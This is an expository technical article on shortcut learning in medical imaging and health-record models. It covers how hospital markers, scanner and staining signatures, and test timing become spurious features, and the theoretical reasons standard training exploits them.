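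In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, researchers trained a standard network on data in which 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 25% of other patients. In data with these proportions, the drain alone gives an AUC of 0.75, even if every patient comes from the same hospital. The network's AUC was 0.995 on a test set where everyone with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did. On a test set where only the patients without a collapsed lung had drains, it was 0.23, which means the network usually gave them a higher score than patients who had a collapsed lung and no drain. A separate network had supplied the drain labels, so some of them were probably wrong, but random errors could not have produced such a consistent reversal.

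Making pneumonia equally common at A and B removes all the information in the corner marker, as the second row of the table shows, but making collapsed lungs equally common at both would leave the drain as informative as before. Testing at another hospital may not reveal that a model relies on the drain, because doctors there also insert drains. Zech and colleagues note that a model exploiting common medical practice may perform well at new hospitals and still have little clinical use.

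A patient trait such as age can affect the disease itself. In Jones and colleagues' example, age raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease and also changes how the brain looks on a scan. They argue that a model should use age, because older patients will be at higher risk at the next hospital too, and that forcing the model to ignore it would make predictions worse. If the model cannot estimate age well from the scan, developers may need to supply it separately.

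But not every association between a trait and a disease deserves this treatment. Jones and colleagues contrast age with race in a dataset of skin biopsies. Patients from some racial groups have less access to a dermatology clinic, and only patients who reach the clinic appear in the data, so the recorded cancer rates partly reflect access to care. Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the path between trait and disease would still exist in an unbiased setting where doctors might use the model, though they admit this rule of thumb is simplistic.

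Several of these mechanisms may contribute to the gap between Mount Sinai and NIH. Some of it could come from age, since older people are more prone to pneumonia everywhere. A model that estimates a patient's age from the X-ray and raises its risk estimate accordingly is using a real risk factor, while one that recognises Mount Sinai's marker is not. Either approach would improve the AUC on the pooled test set.

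Data alone cannot show which features are safe to use. *Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) proves this for images and labels from a single member of a nuisance-varying family. For any training method, there is a family in which one model is 90% accurate on every member, but the method's model does no better than chance on some member. The proof uses two families that share the same dataset but require different models. Suppose, for example, that cloudy lungs and a corner mark each match the diagnosis in 90% of training images. The numbers would be the same if the mark were the true sign of disease and the cloudiness an accident of the scanner. Developers can rule that out because they know what pneumonia does to lungs and where markers come from, but this knowledge has to come from outside the dataset.

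### One hospital with several scanners

The arithmetic of the two-hospital example also applies within a single hospital. A and B could be an intensive care ward and an outpatient clinic in the same building, each with its own X-ray machine. Any trace that identifies the machine would then have an AUC of 0.80 across the hospital and 0.5 within each department.

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, found both parts of this mechanism within the Mount Sinai health system. They studied 23,557 hip X-rays from 12 machines and could identify the scanner model from the image with an AUC of 1.00. Of 19 variables describing the patients and their care, 15 were associated with fracture across the whole dataset, and the other four on at least one machine. Variables such as the department, the machine and the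 urgency of the order alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for a model that used only the image.

The researchers suspect that triage linked the machines to fractures, because staff send patients with different symptoms to different places. When they compared patients with similar traits and symptoms, the odds of fracture were equal on the two most common machines, which supports this explanation. Fractures were also less strongly associated with the process of care in data from an emergency department in Adelaide than at Mount Sinai, perhaps because Mount Sinai's X-rays came from a wider mix of inpatients, outpatients and emergency patients.

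Triage complicates the graph because it can make the machine's trace partly a result of the disease, as a chest drain is. This happens, for example, when a suspected fracture determines which machine a patient goes to. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes an extreme possibility, in which a hospital keeps one X-ray machine in a ward reserved for COVID-19 patients. A model that recognised the machine could then identify the disease without using any information from the lungs. The association is still specific to that hospital, since another may use the same machine for everybody.

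The size of the effect depends on how many X-rays come from each department as well as on the difference in prevalence. Pneumonia was more common on Mount Sinai's wards than in its emergency department, but 28,841 of the portable X-rays came from the wards and only 2,235 from the emergency department. By the formula above, predicting pneumonia from the department alone gives an AUC of 0.51, because nearly all patients, with or without pneumonia, were on the wards.

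Expected associations can also be weak or absent. The curators of Britain's national collection of COVID-19 scans suspected that portable X-ray machines would be used more often for COVID-19 patients, because staff can take them into quarantine wards. According to *An overview of the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database*, portable machines produced an estimated 14.3% of X-rays from positive patients and 16.7% from negative ones. The ratio of positive to negative patients varied somewhat between manufacturers, though.

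Even machines of the same model can leave different traces in their images. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) examined four units of one scanner that uses laser light and ultrasound to image tissue. Networks could tell two of the units apart perfectly from scans of patients, even after the researchers had corrected the known defects. The researchers then trained other networks to detect peripheral artery disease, varying the correlation between unit and disease on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Networks trained on data with no correlation performed about equally well whatever the correlation in the test data. Those trained with a correlation of 0.5 did well only if the test data had the same correlation or a stronger one. The trace therefore became a shortcut only when it also predicted the disease in the training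 data. On the same scale, the correlation between marker and pneumonia in the two-hospital example is 0.48. The scanner units were at different centres, but the same thing could happen with two units in one hospital.

Scanner differences can still cause failures without any such correlation. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect COVID-19 on X-rays from one Fujifilm model at one Spanish hospital. Half the images from each machine in the study showed COVID-19, so knowing which machine took an image did not help predict the disease. The network still did no better than chance on images from a General Electric machine at a second hospital, where its AUC was 0.335 lower. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to differences in how the two machines convert X-ray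 exposure into brightness. Each test set had only 94 images, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a drop this large.

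## What marks an image or a record with its hospital

Hospitals leave traces in their data at almost every step between the patient and the stored file. A technician puts a marker next to the patient, a machine converts X-ray exposure into brightness, a laboratory stains a slice of tissue, and a doctor decides when to order a blood test. Anyone can see the marker and cover it up, but the other traces are harder to remove because they are in the same pixels and numbers as the signs of disease.

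### X-rays and mammograms

Letters and symbols are the most obvious marks. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) compares two collections of mammograms in which a small marker shows the view. The markers from Washington University in St. Louis are bright and contain text, while those in the British OPTIMAM collection are dimmer and have no text. For chest X-rays, Zech and colleagues averaged maps of the regions that most influenced a network trained to recognize the hospital. The corners, where technicians place metal markers to show left or right, contributed especially strongly.

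The machine and its software affect the whole image. The mammography study also shows images from two scanner models that differ slightly in contrast and brightness, and a network can easily detect the difference. Portable machines make the heart look larger than on a standard X-ray, because the plate goes behind a patient lying in bed and the beam usually passes from front to back.

It is hard to say how much each of these contributes. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) trained a network to tell which of four large public collections a chest X-ray came from. It concluded that the collections have strong signatures that a network learns easily, and named scanner hardware, imaging protocols, later processing and text as possible causes. The patients probably differ between the collections too, so some of what the network recognised may not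 have been an artifact.

Cropping or masking the markers removes only the clues that people notice. Most regions of Zech's X-rays were each enough to identify the hospital, and other researchers have identified it from crops of 8 by 8 pixels. A contrast setting affects every pixel, so cropping doesn't remove its effect. Standardising the brightness doesn't solve the problem either. Badgeley and colleagues gave all their hip X-rays the same average brightness and the same spread around it, and shrank them to 299 by 299 pixels, but could still identify the scanner model perfectly. Two images with the same average and spread can still differ in sharpness, noise, or how bright bone looks next to muscle.

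### Tissue slides

To make a slide, a laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue and usually stains it with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin turns most other structures pink. A scanner then makes a digital image, which researchers divide into small squares called patches. Laboratories differ at each step. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) calls sensitivity to staining a major barrier to using pathology models in practice.

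Stain colour can't be cropped out, because it is in the same pixels as the cells. Software can make the colours of different slides more alike, but *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that this doesn't directly address differences in scanner optics, resolution or compression, and may suppress colours that matter for the diagnosis.

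The same paper reports an experiment that separates the effects of staining and scanning. It uses PLISM, a public dataset of slices from one block of tissue samples, stained in 13 ways and each scanned on seven machines. Seven foundation models were given a patch and had to find the matching patch, made with a different scanner or stain, among 256 candidates. They succeeded 75% to 98% of the time across scanners and 56% to 83% across stains, so staining seems to change the representation more than scanning does. Part of the difference arises because a slice can take only one stain, so the stain comparison used neighbouring slices with slightly different cells.

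In other data, images group by scanner. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) plots representations from the foundation model Phikon-v2 for lymph-node patches from five Dutch centres. Patches from the three centres with the same scanner formed a single cloud, while the other two centres, each with a different scanner, formed separate clouds. When an algorithm grouped the patches by similarity, the groups partly matched the centres but were unrelated to whether a patch contained cancer.

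Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, found that noise, brightness changes and JPEG compression disturbed twelve pathology models more than stain changes did. Across distortions of increasing strength, the average AUC was about 0.4 to 0.6 for noise, brightness and compression, and 0.6 to 0.75 for stain and colour changes. This ranking depends on how strong the researchers made each kind of distortion, so it doesn't establish which matters most in real hospitals. More encouragingly, *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found in controlled experiments on soft-tissue tumours that several foundation models were fairly robust to changes of both stain and scanner, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining.

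A signature can be specific to a single slide rather than a whole hospital. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, took patches from nine prostate slides, each from a different patient but all from one Dutch hospital. Using the representations of seven foundation models, they could identify the slide for 81% to 90% of patches, compared with 11% by guessing. Some of this accuracy must come from the patients' own tissue. In tests of hospital recognition, if patches from one slide appear in both the training and test data, a network can seem to recognise the hospital when it has only recognised the slide.

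Such signatures can become strong clues because of how researchers assemble public data. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a widely used public archive, has slides from more than 140 institutions. Each of its source codes stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so a model that could infer the code from an image could also identify the cancer. Recognising the institution alone is less informative, because some institutions supplied slides of several cancers under different codes.

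### Medical centres in the representations of foundation models

In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten foundation models on 2,000 TCGA patches covering five cancer types and five centres. A simple classifier trained on the representations from Phikon-v2 identified the centre for 99.3% of patches and the cancer type for 83%. The model with the lowest accuracy on centres, 69%, was also very weak on cancer types, at 49%. A low score for recognising centres can therefore just mean that a representation contains little information of any kind.

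The researchers also found each patch's nearest neighbours, the 50 other patches with the most similar representations. They counted how many neighbours had the same cancer type as the patch and how many came from the same centre, then added up each count over all patches. Their robustness index is the first total divided by the second. A value above 1 means that neighbours share the cancer type more often than the centre. Virchow2 was the only model above 1, with a value of 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

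De Jong and colleagues also found that a classifier confused two cancers because the slides came from the same centre. It classified each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours, and for wrongly classified patches they looked at the neighbours that had voted for the wrong cancer. They did this for breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied slides. If the centre made no difference, about a fifth of these misleading neighbours would have come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did.

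Kömen and de Jong's team developed this work into PathoROB, a public benchmark. Their study, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, found weaknesses in all 20 foundation models tested. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, the benchmark has about 100,000 image patches of 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. The centre could be predicted from the models' representations with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had associated the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

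PathoROB has a new version of the robustness index, which Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, set out in detail:

1. Take one patch and find its k nearest neighbours, leaving out patches from the same slide.
2. Count the neighbours of the same biological class from other centres. Call this number SO, for "same class, other centre".
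3. Count the neighbours of other classes from the same centre. Call this number OS.
4. Repeat this for every patch, add up the counts, and calculate SO / (SO + OS).

The index runs from 0 to 1, and a value above 0.5 means the class influences these neighbours more than the centre does. The researchers find, for each model, the k at which neighbours best predict the class, then use the median of these values for all models.

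Suppose a tumour patch from hospital A has 11 nearest neighbours: six tumour patches from A, three tumour patches from B, one normal patch from A and one normal patch from B. SO is 3 and OS is 1, so this patch alone would give an index of 0.75. The older index would be 9/7, or about 1.29, because nine neighbours share the patch's class and seven share its hospital. The new index leaves out the six tumour patches from A, which count on both sides of the older ratio and pull it towards 1, because we can't tell whether class or hospital brought them close.

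Ebbert and Della Corte quote scores of 0.463 to 0.877 for the 20 models, taken from the 2025 preprint of the PathoROB study. Filiot and colleagues measured ten models again and got a similar range, from 0.469 for Phikon-v2 to 0.886 for GenBio-PathFM, a newer model. These scores are averages over three datasets and can hide large differences between them. Phikon-v2 scored 0.768 on one dataset but only 0.019 on Camelyon, the Dutch lymph-node data.

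Grisi and colleagues' results for Camelyon show why testing whether the centre can be recognised is different from measuring its influence. The percentages below are the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour vote, averaged over classes or centres.

| Foundation model | Accuracy for tumour or normal | Accuracy for centre | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.81 |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.66 |
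| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.11 |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.01 |

All four representations make it easy to identify both the tumour and the centre. But they differ in whether a patch is closer to patches of its own class from other centres or to patches of another class from its own centre. In Virchow2 the patches of the same class are mostly closer, while in Hibou-L those from the same centre nearly always are. Even the representation from a network trained on ordinary photographs was enough to identify the centre with 91% accuracy, so a model doesn't need training on tissue to represent the centre's signature.

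One weakness of the index is that it compares models on different sets of patches. On Camelyon, most patches had no neighbours of either informative type among their nearest 11, because patches that matched in both class and centre filled the list. Only 10% to 46% of patches counted towards the score, depending on the model. Grisi and colleagues propose instead comparing how far each patch is from the five nearest patches of each informative type. By this measure, the centre mattered at least as much as the class for 13% of patches with Virchow2 and 99% with Hibou-L.

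The researchers then trained classifiers on data with increasingly strong links between centre and class. Models whose representations gave more weight to the class generally lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets. Developers can therefore get some warning of shortcuts by examining how a representation is organised before training a classifier on it, at least for centres they have labelled.

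### Health records

A health record shows what the staff decided to measure and when. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and 272 kinds of laboratory test. For most of the tests, they compared two ways of predicting whether a patient would be alive three years later. Both used the patient's age, sex and race. One added the test result, and the other added the test's timing: the hour, the day of the week and how long ago the patient had last had the test, if ever. For 174 tests, at least one of the two predicted survival better than age, sex and race alone. For 118 of these (68%), the timing predicted survival better than the result.

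White blood cell counts are one example. Among patients with a normal count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived three years. Among those tested at 4 p.m., 93.0% of patients with an abnormally low count survived that long, as did 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. This is because doctors rarely order a blood test in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient. For 233 of the 272 tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test at all was associated with survival. Patients who had the test usually had lower survival, but for 22 tests, including cholesterol tests typical of routine check-ups, they had higher survival.

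The timing of a test can reflect both the patient's illness and the hospital's routine. Illness can lead a doctor to order a test, just as a collapsed lung leads to a chest drain. But *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes how staff often draw blood in the early morning so that the results are ready for the ward round. At a hospital that does this at 4 a.m., a test at that hour may show only that the patient stayed overnight. A model trained at a hospital where staff order night-time tests because they are worried about a patient would overestimate the risk to these patients. Agniel and colleagues warn that a model built on such timing might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied. They pooled the data from both, so their results don't show how much hospitals' habits differ.

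*Prediction across healthcare settings* compared hospitals directly, using emergency department records to predict which patients would be admitted. Age, triage score and the number of laboratory tests were useful predictors at every hospital, but the involvement of particular staff members, the patient's postal code and certain types of test were useful only at some. For example, an order for a venous blood gas test helped predict admission at two children's hospitals but not at a third hospital.

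Coding habits and reference ranges also vary between hospitals. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* compares two children's hospitals with demographically similar patients. The hospitals differed greatly in how often admissions received certain diagnosis codes, and also in how often staff ordered tests and in the range of results that counted as normal. The same blood value could therefore appear as "high" in one hospital's records and "normal" in the other's. Developers often use diagnosis codes as labels, so a difference in coding can change both the model's input and the outcome it has to predict. Money affects coding too. Agniel and colleagues cite a study in which payments for depression screening greatly increased new depression-related diagnoses.

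The templates, abbreviations and phrasing in doctors' notes could identify a hospital, as in the hypothetical research centre that Feder and colleagues describe. These would remain even if the hospital's name were deleted. Blanks in a table of test results are also hard to hide. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes filling in missing laboratory values with a separate model, but reports that information about which tests patients had had remained partly accessible to the predictor.

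These habits also change over time. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) defines a site as a location in both time and space, so the same hospital a few years later can count as a new site.

### A recognisable signature is not proof of use

Zhang's experiment on UNI showed that a representation can reveal the hospital even if the diagnosis hardly depends on that information. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, one for cloudiness in the lungs and one for image contrast, and contrast differs enough between hospitals A and B to identify them. If the final step calculates the pneumonia score from cloudiness alone, contrast has no effect on the score. If the final step also uses contrast, the model has a shortcut. The representation is the same in both cases, so testing whether it reveals the hospital gives the same result.

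Badgeley and colleagues looked for this difference in models for hip fractures. They first tried to predict 20 variables from each X-ray: fracture, five patient traits and 14 details of hospital process, such as the technician and the time between order and scan. All 20 predictions were better than chance. They predicted the scanner's manufacturer with an AUC of 0.98. They predicted whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority about as well as the fracture itself, with AUCs of 0.79 and 0.78.

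To find out what the fracture predictions depended on, the researchers built several smaller test sets. Each contained the same 207 X-rays with fractures and about as many without. They chose the X-rays without fractures at random for one set, and for the others used X-rays from patients who resembled the fracture patients in more and more ways.

| How the comparison patients were chosen | AUC for fracture |
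|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar in age and sex | 0.76 |
| Similar in all five patient traits, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Similar in patient traits and hospital process | 0.52 |

Part of the drop to 0.67 may reflect real risk factors, since people who have just fallen are more likely to have a fracture at any hospital. When the researchers also matched patients on variables such as scanner, department and order priority, the model's score dropped to 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), no better than guessing. Matching doesn't remove the fractures from the images, so a model that recognised broken bone should still have done well.

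The model's design made this result more likely. Its network had learned from everyday photographs, and the researchers kept only ten summary numbers from its representation of each X-ray. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those ten. The final step therefore had plenty of information about the scanner but perhaps very little about thin fracture lines, which can also disappear when an image is shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels. Only 572 of the 17,587 training X-rays showed a fracture.

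Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching test on a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and fully matched comparison patients. The model cropped each X-ray around the hip joint and examined the joint at a much higher resolution than the Mount Sinai model used. It had also learned from about twice as many images, with a higher share of fractures. The cropping may have helped by removing marks at the edges, but the two models differed in too many ways to tell how much. The Adelaide test was also less strict, because the data included fewer variables for matching patients. Even so, there was no sign that the Adelaide model needed the clues the Mount Sinai model had depended on.

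## Why standard training uses the artifact

Standard training means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data. If a disease is more common at some hospitals than others, and the image leaves some doubt about the diagnosis, a model can lower this error by using any artifact that reveals the hospital. Networks also learn to use artifacts even when the signs of disease would be enough to diagnose it, and theorists have proposed several explanations for this.

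### The prediction with the lowest loss

During training, developers usually measure error with the log loss. For each patient, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome. A sick patient adds 0.11 to the loss if the model predicted a 90% risk, and 4.6 if it predicted 1%.

Suppose a model cannot tell the patients in a group apart, and a share q of them are sick. If it gives them all a risk of p, their average loss is

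−q · ln p − (1 − q) · ln(1 − p).

The average log loss is lowest when p equals q, so the best possible model gives each patient the true frequency of disease among training patients with the same image, p(disease | image). In their 2021 paper on nuisances, Puli and colleagues score models by how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones, which ranks models in the same order as the average log loss. The image includes the corner with the marker as well as the lungs, so a model that ignores an informative marker has a higher loss than the best possible model.

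We can work out what the best prediction looks like when an image shows a marker that identifies the hospital and a sign of disease, such as a cloudy patch. Assume that the sign is equally common among sick patients at every hospital, and likewise among healthy ones. The odds of disease are its probability divided by the probability of no disease. By Bayes' rule,

odds(disease | hospital, sign) = odds(disease | hospital) · p(sign | sick) / p(sign | healthy).

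The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the sign is among the sick than among the healthy. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of disease = log-odds of prevalence at the recognised hospital + log-likelihood ratio of the sign.

The final step of a typical network has the same form. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation and converts it from log-odds into a probability. If one of those numbers shows which hospital the image came from, the final step needs only one more weight to use it. If the marker identifies the hospital imperfectly, the first term becomes the log-odds of disease among all patients with that marker.

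### Predicted risks at the two hospitals

In the two-hospital example, 40% of patients at hospital A have pneumonia, compared with 1% at hospital B, so the log-odds of pneumonia start at −0.41 at A and −4.60 at B. Suppose that at both hospitals the cloudy patch appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it. Its likelihood ratio is 4, so seeing it adds 1.39 to the log-odds, and not seeing it subtracts 1.39.

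| Hospital and sign | Patients | With pneumonia | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, sign present | 440 | 320 | 72.7% |
| A, sign absent | 560 | 80 | 14.3% |
| B, sign present | 206 | 8 | 3.9% |
| B, sign absent | 794 | 2 | 0.25% |

A patient at A with no cloudy patch gets a higher score than a patient at B who has one, because being at A rather than B raises the log-odds by 4.19, while having the patch raises them by only 2.77. Every risk in the table is correct for the training hospitals, even though the ranking looks odd medically.

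A model that uses only the sign has an AUC of 0.80, both in the pooled data and within each hospital. Adding the marker raises the pooled AUC to 0.914 and lowers the average log loss from 0.379 to 0.268. The AUC within each hospital stays at 0.80, because the marker adds the same number to the log-odds of every patient there, which doesn't change their order.

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* describes this effect as standard training calibrating predictions for each group to that group's prevalence in the training data, and therefore proposes recalibration as a remedy. On a test set where chest drains and collapsed lungs were unrelated, one of its classifiers, built on the foundation model MedImageInsight, overestimated the risk for patients with a drain and underestimated it for the others.

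Ignoring a spurious correlation can therefore make a model worse on an internal test. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind for regression with many input variables. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls such a conflict a structural failure and cites a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious lesions. The surgeons may have known things that the photograph didn't show, in which case the most accurate model for the training data would have had to use the ink.

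### When the signs of disease would be enough

The statistical argument applies only if the image leaves the diagnosis uncertain. If every patient with pneumonia had the cloudy patch and nobody else did, the prevalence term would make no difference, and a model could reach the lowest loss without the marker. Yet networks still learn shortcuts in such tasks. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities. The hair alone determines the answer, but standard training produces models that also rely on the person's gender.

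Some medical labels come closer to this case than others. When a radiologist assigns the label from the same X-ray, the image should contain nearly everything needed to predict it. But if the label comes from a laboratory test for COVID-19, some positive patients will have normal-looking lungs, so knowing the hospital will still help predict the label however well the model reads the image. Explanations based on the training process therefore matter most for labels that radiologists assign from the image.

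### Preference for simple features

Training usually works by gradient descent, which changes the model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) calculates each step from a small random batch of examples. One explanation for shortcuts is that models trained this way tend to rely on simple features, which is called simplicity bias.

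Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure how simple a feature is by counting the straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes using that feature alone. The brightness of a marker needs only one cut-off, while a blood value that is dangerous when too low or too high needs two. For some features in their artificial data, the class changes up to six times as the value rises.

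Their proof covers a network with one hidden layer. In the data, either of two features could predict the label perfectly, one with a single cut-off and the other with two, and the remaining features were noise. After training, the network relied almost entirely on the simpler feature, and its weights for the other had hardly moved from their random starting values. The proof assumes small starting weights, a large training set and a fixed number of training steps.

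The researchers found the same behaviour in larger networks trained on images. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with zeros always above cars and ones always above trucks. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digits. Shuffling the photographs between images did not change their predictions, although one of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

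In another experiment, the simple feature could predict only 95% of labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. The networks still used only the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on the internal test. With the simple feature removed, the same networks reached 100%. The log-odds formula can't explain this result, because using the complex features would have lowered the loss.

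Shah and colleagues only conjecture that spurious features in real data are simple. A bright letter in the corner of an X-ray is simple, but a faint noise pattern from a scanner may not be. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images because features are hard to define in real ones. They give a rigorous definition and proof, but again only for networks with one hidden layer.

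Two theory papers from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether SGD favours shortcuts. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves that it does in the XOR model, a standard test case in which the answer depends on whether two inputs differ. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* concludes that gradient descent on the full dataset favours shortcuts but that SGD favours the correct features. Its proof assumes that different parts of a network specialise in different features, and that the correct features always give the right answer. Its conclusion is hard to reconcile with the experiments by Shah and colleagues, in which networks trained with SGD learned the shortcut.

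The amount of data may also matter. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as data compression. The total to minimise is the length of the model's description plus the length of the information needed to recover the labels from its predictions. In the two-hospital example, using the marker as well as the sign shortens the second part by about 320 bits for 2,000 patients, so a rule for reading the marker is worth including if its description takes fewer bits than that. With 200 patients the saving would be only 32 bits, enough for a very simple rule but not for one that recognises a complicated noise pattern.

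This view predicts that more data can make a model either more or less reliable. More patients help if they justify learning a complex sign of disease that predicts better than a simple artifact. But they can also justify learning a complex trace of the environment that a smaller dataset would not have supported. Kasetty and colleagues confirmed the predicted sequence of features on a partly artificial benchmark. In the two-hospital example, more patients from A and B would only strengthen the case for using the marker, because it carries information that the sign lacks.

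### Margins and slow unlearning

Networks learn shortcuts even when the real feature is just as simple, so simplicity bias cannot be the whole explanation. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks they had deliberately made easy. The real feature always gave the right answer and looked the same in every environment. The spurious feature had two values, was right only part of the time, and was unrelated to the real feature among examples with the same label.

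The explanation depends on the margin, which measures how far an example's score is on the correct side of the boundary. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on the log loss approaches the max-margin solution, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Finding this solution is equivalent to finding the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. In the simplest task, where each example has only the real and the spurious feature, the max-margin solution doesn't use the spurious feature. A correlation in the training data is therefore not enough to make a max-margin model rely on that feature.

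Some real images are harder to classify than others. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that a model needs larger weights to separate more images, perhaps because a larger set contains more hard cases. The model can keep its weights small by using a marker to classify the majority of patients, for whom the marker matches the correct diagnosis, and using the real feature mainly for the minority.

For their easy tasks, they proved how large the marker's weight w must be. If r is the size of the weights needed for the minority divided by the size needed for everyone, using only the real feature, then

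1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6. If the minority is as hard to classify as the whole dataset, r is 1 and w cannot be above zero. A stronger correlation leaves a smaller minority, which lowers r and raises the minimum weight.

The second problem is the speed of training. At the start, before the model has learned anything, each feature gets a push proportional to how often it agrees with the label minus how often it disagrees. In the two-hospital example, the marker agrees with the pneumonia label for 1,390 patients and disagrees for 610, so its push is 0.39. The cloudy patch gets a push of 0.60. If pneumonia were equally common at both hospitals, the marker's push would be zero.

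Later steps can reduce the marker's influence, but those steps get smaller as the loss falls. In the easy tasks, even when the final solution would not use the spurious feature, its influence relative to the real feature declines only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. The relative influence at t = 1,000 would not halve until t = 1,000,000.

To isolate this effect in networks, the researchers made two copies of each image, one with the spurious feature agreeing with the label and one with it disagreeing. They duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Duplicates don't change which boundary has the largest margin, yet networks trained on this set relied more on the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced set.

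In a 2023 paper, Puli and colleagues trained a max-margin linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 input numbers each. One number always gave the correct label. Another agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and the remaining 298 were noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data in which the large feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

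Because the shortcut feature was ten times as large, a small weight on it was enough to give most training examples a good margin. The model could fit the remaining examples by memorising their noise. Puli and colleagues proved that this happens when the exceptions are few, the noise has enough dimensions and the shortcut is large enough. Contrast settings might act as a large feature in medical images, since they alter every pixel while a thin fracture line alters only a few.

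The max-margin explanation is also incomplete. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) analyses training with the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation of how a network learns. Shortcut features correspond to the directions in which the network learns fastest. The paper proves that in linear networks, these features can still dominate the predictions when the training method controls the margins.

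### Large networks and memorised patients

An overparameterized model has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data perfectly. It can use the marker and still classify every training patient correctly if it memorises the patients for whom the marker is misleading.

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different sizes to recognise blond hair in photographs where it was much more common among women. They divided the people in the photographs into four groups by hair colour and gender, gave the rare groups extra weight in training, and recorded the error for the group with the highest error. This worst-group error was 25.6% for the smallest network and above 60% for networks large enough to fit all the training photographs, although the larger networks had lower average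 error. Without the extra weight, worst-group error was high at every network size.

Their explanation is that large models tend towards solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. In the two-hospital example, a rule that predicts pneumonia whenever the cloudy patch is present gets 400 of the 2,000 patients wrong, while a rule that also requires A's marker gets 210 wrong. A model that has to fit every patient would therefore need to memorise about half as many if it used the marker.

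Sagawa and colleagues proved that this preference can cause a large linear model to misclassify at least two-thirds of the worst group, while a small one misclassifies less than a quarter. But their proof applies to an extreme case in which the spurious feature is wrong for no more than about one example in 2,000. The problem doesn't require extra parameters, since Puli and colleagues' linear model had 300 weights and 1,000 training examples.

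### Different models with the same internal score

Chance can also affect how much a model relies on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish structural failure, where models trained the same way should share the same defects, from underspecification, where their defects can differ.

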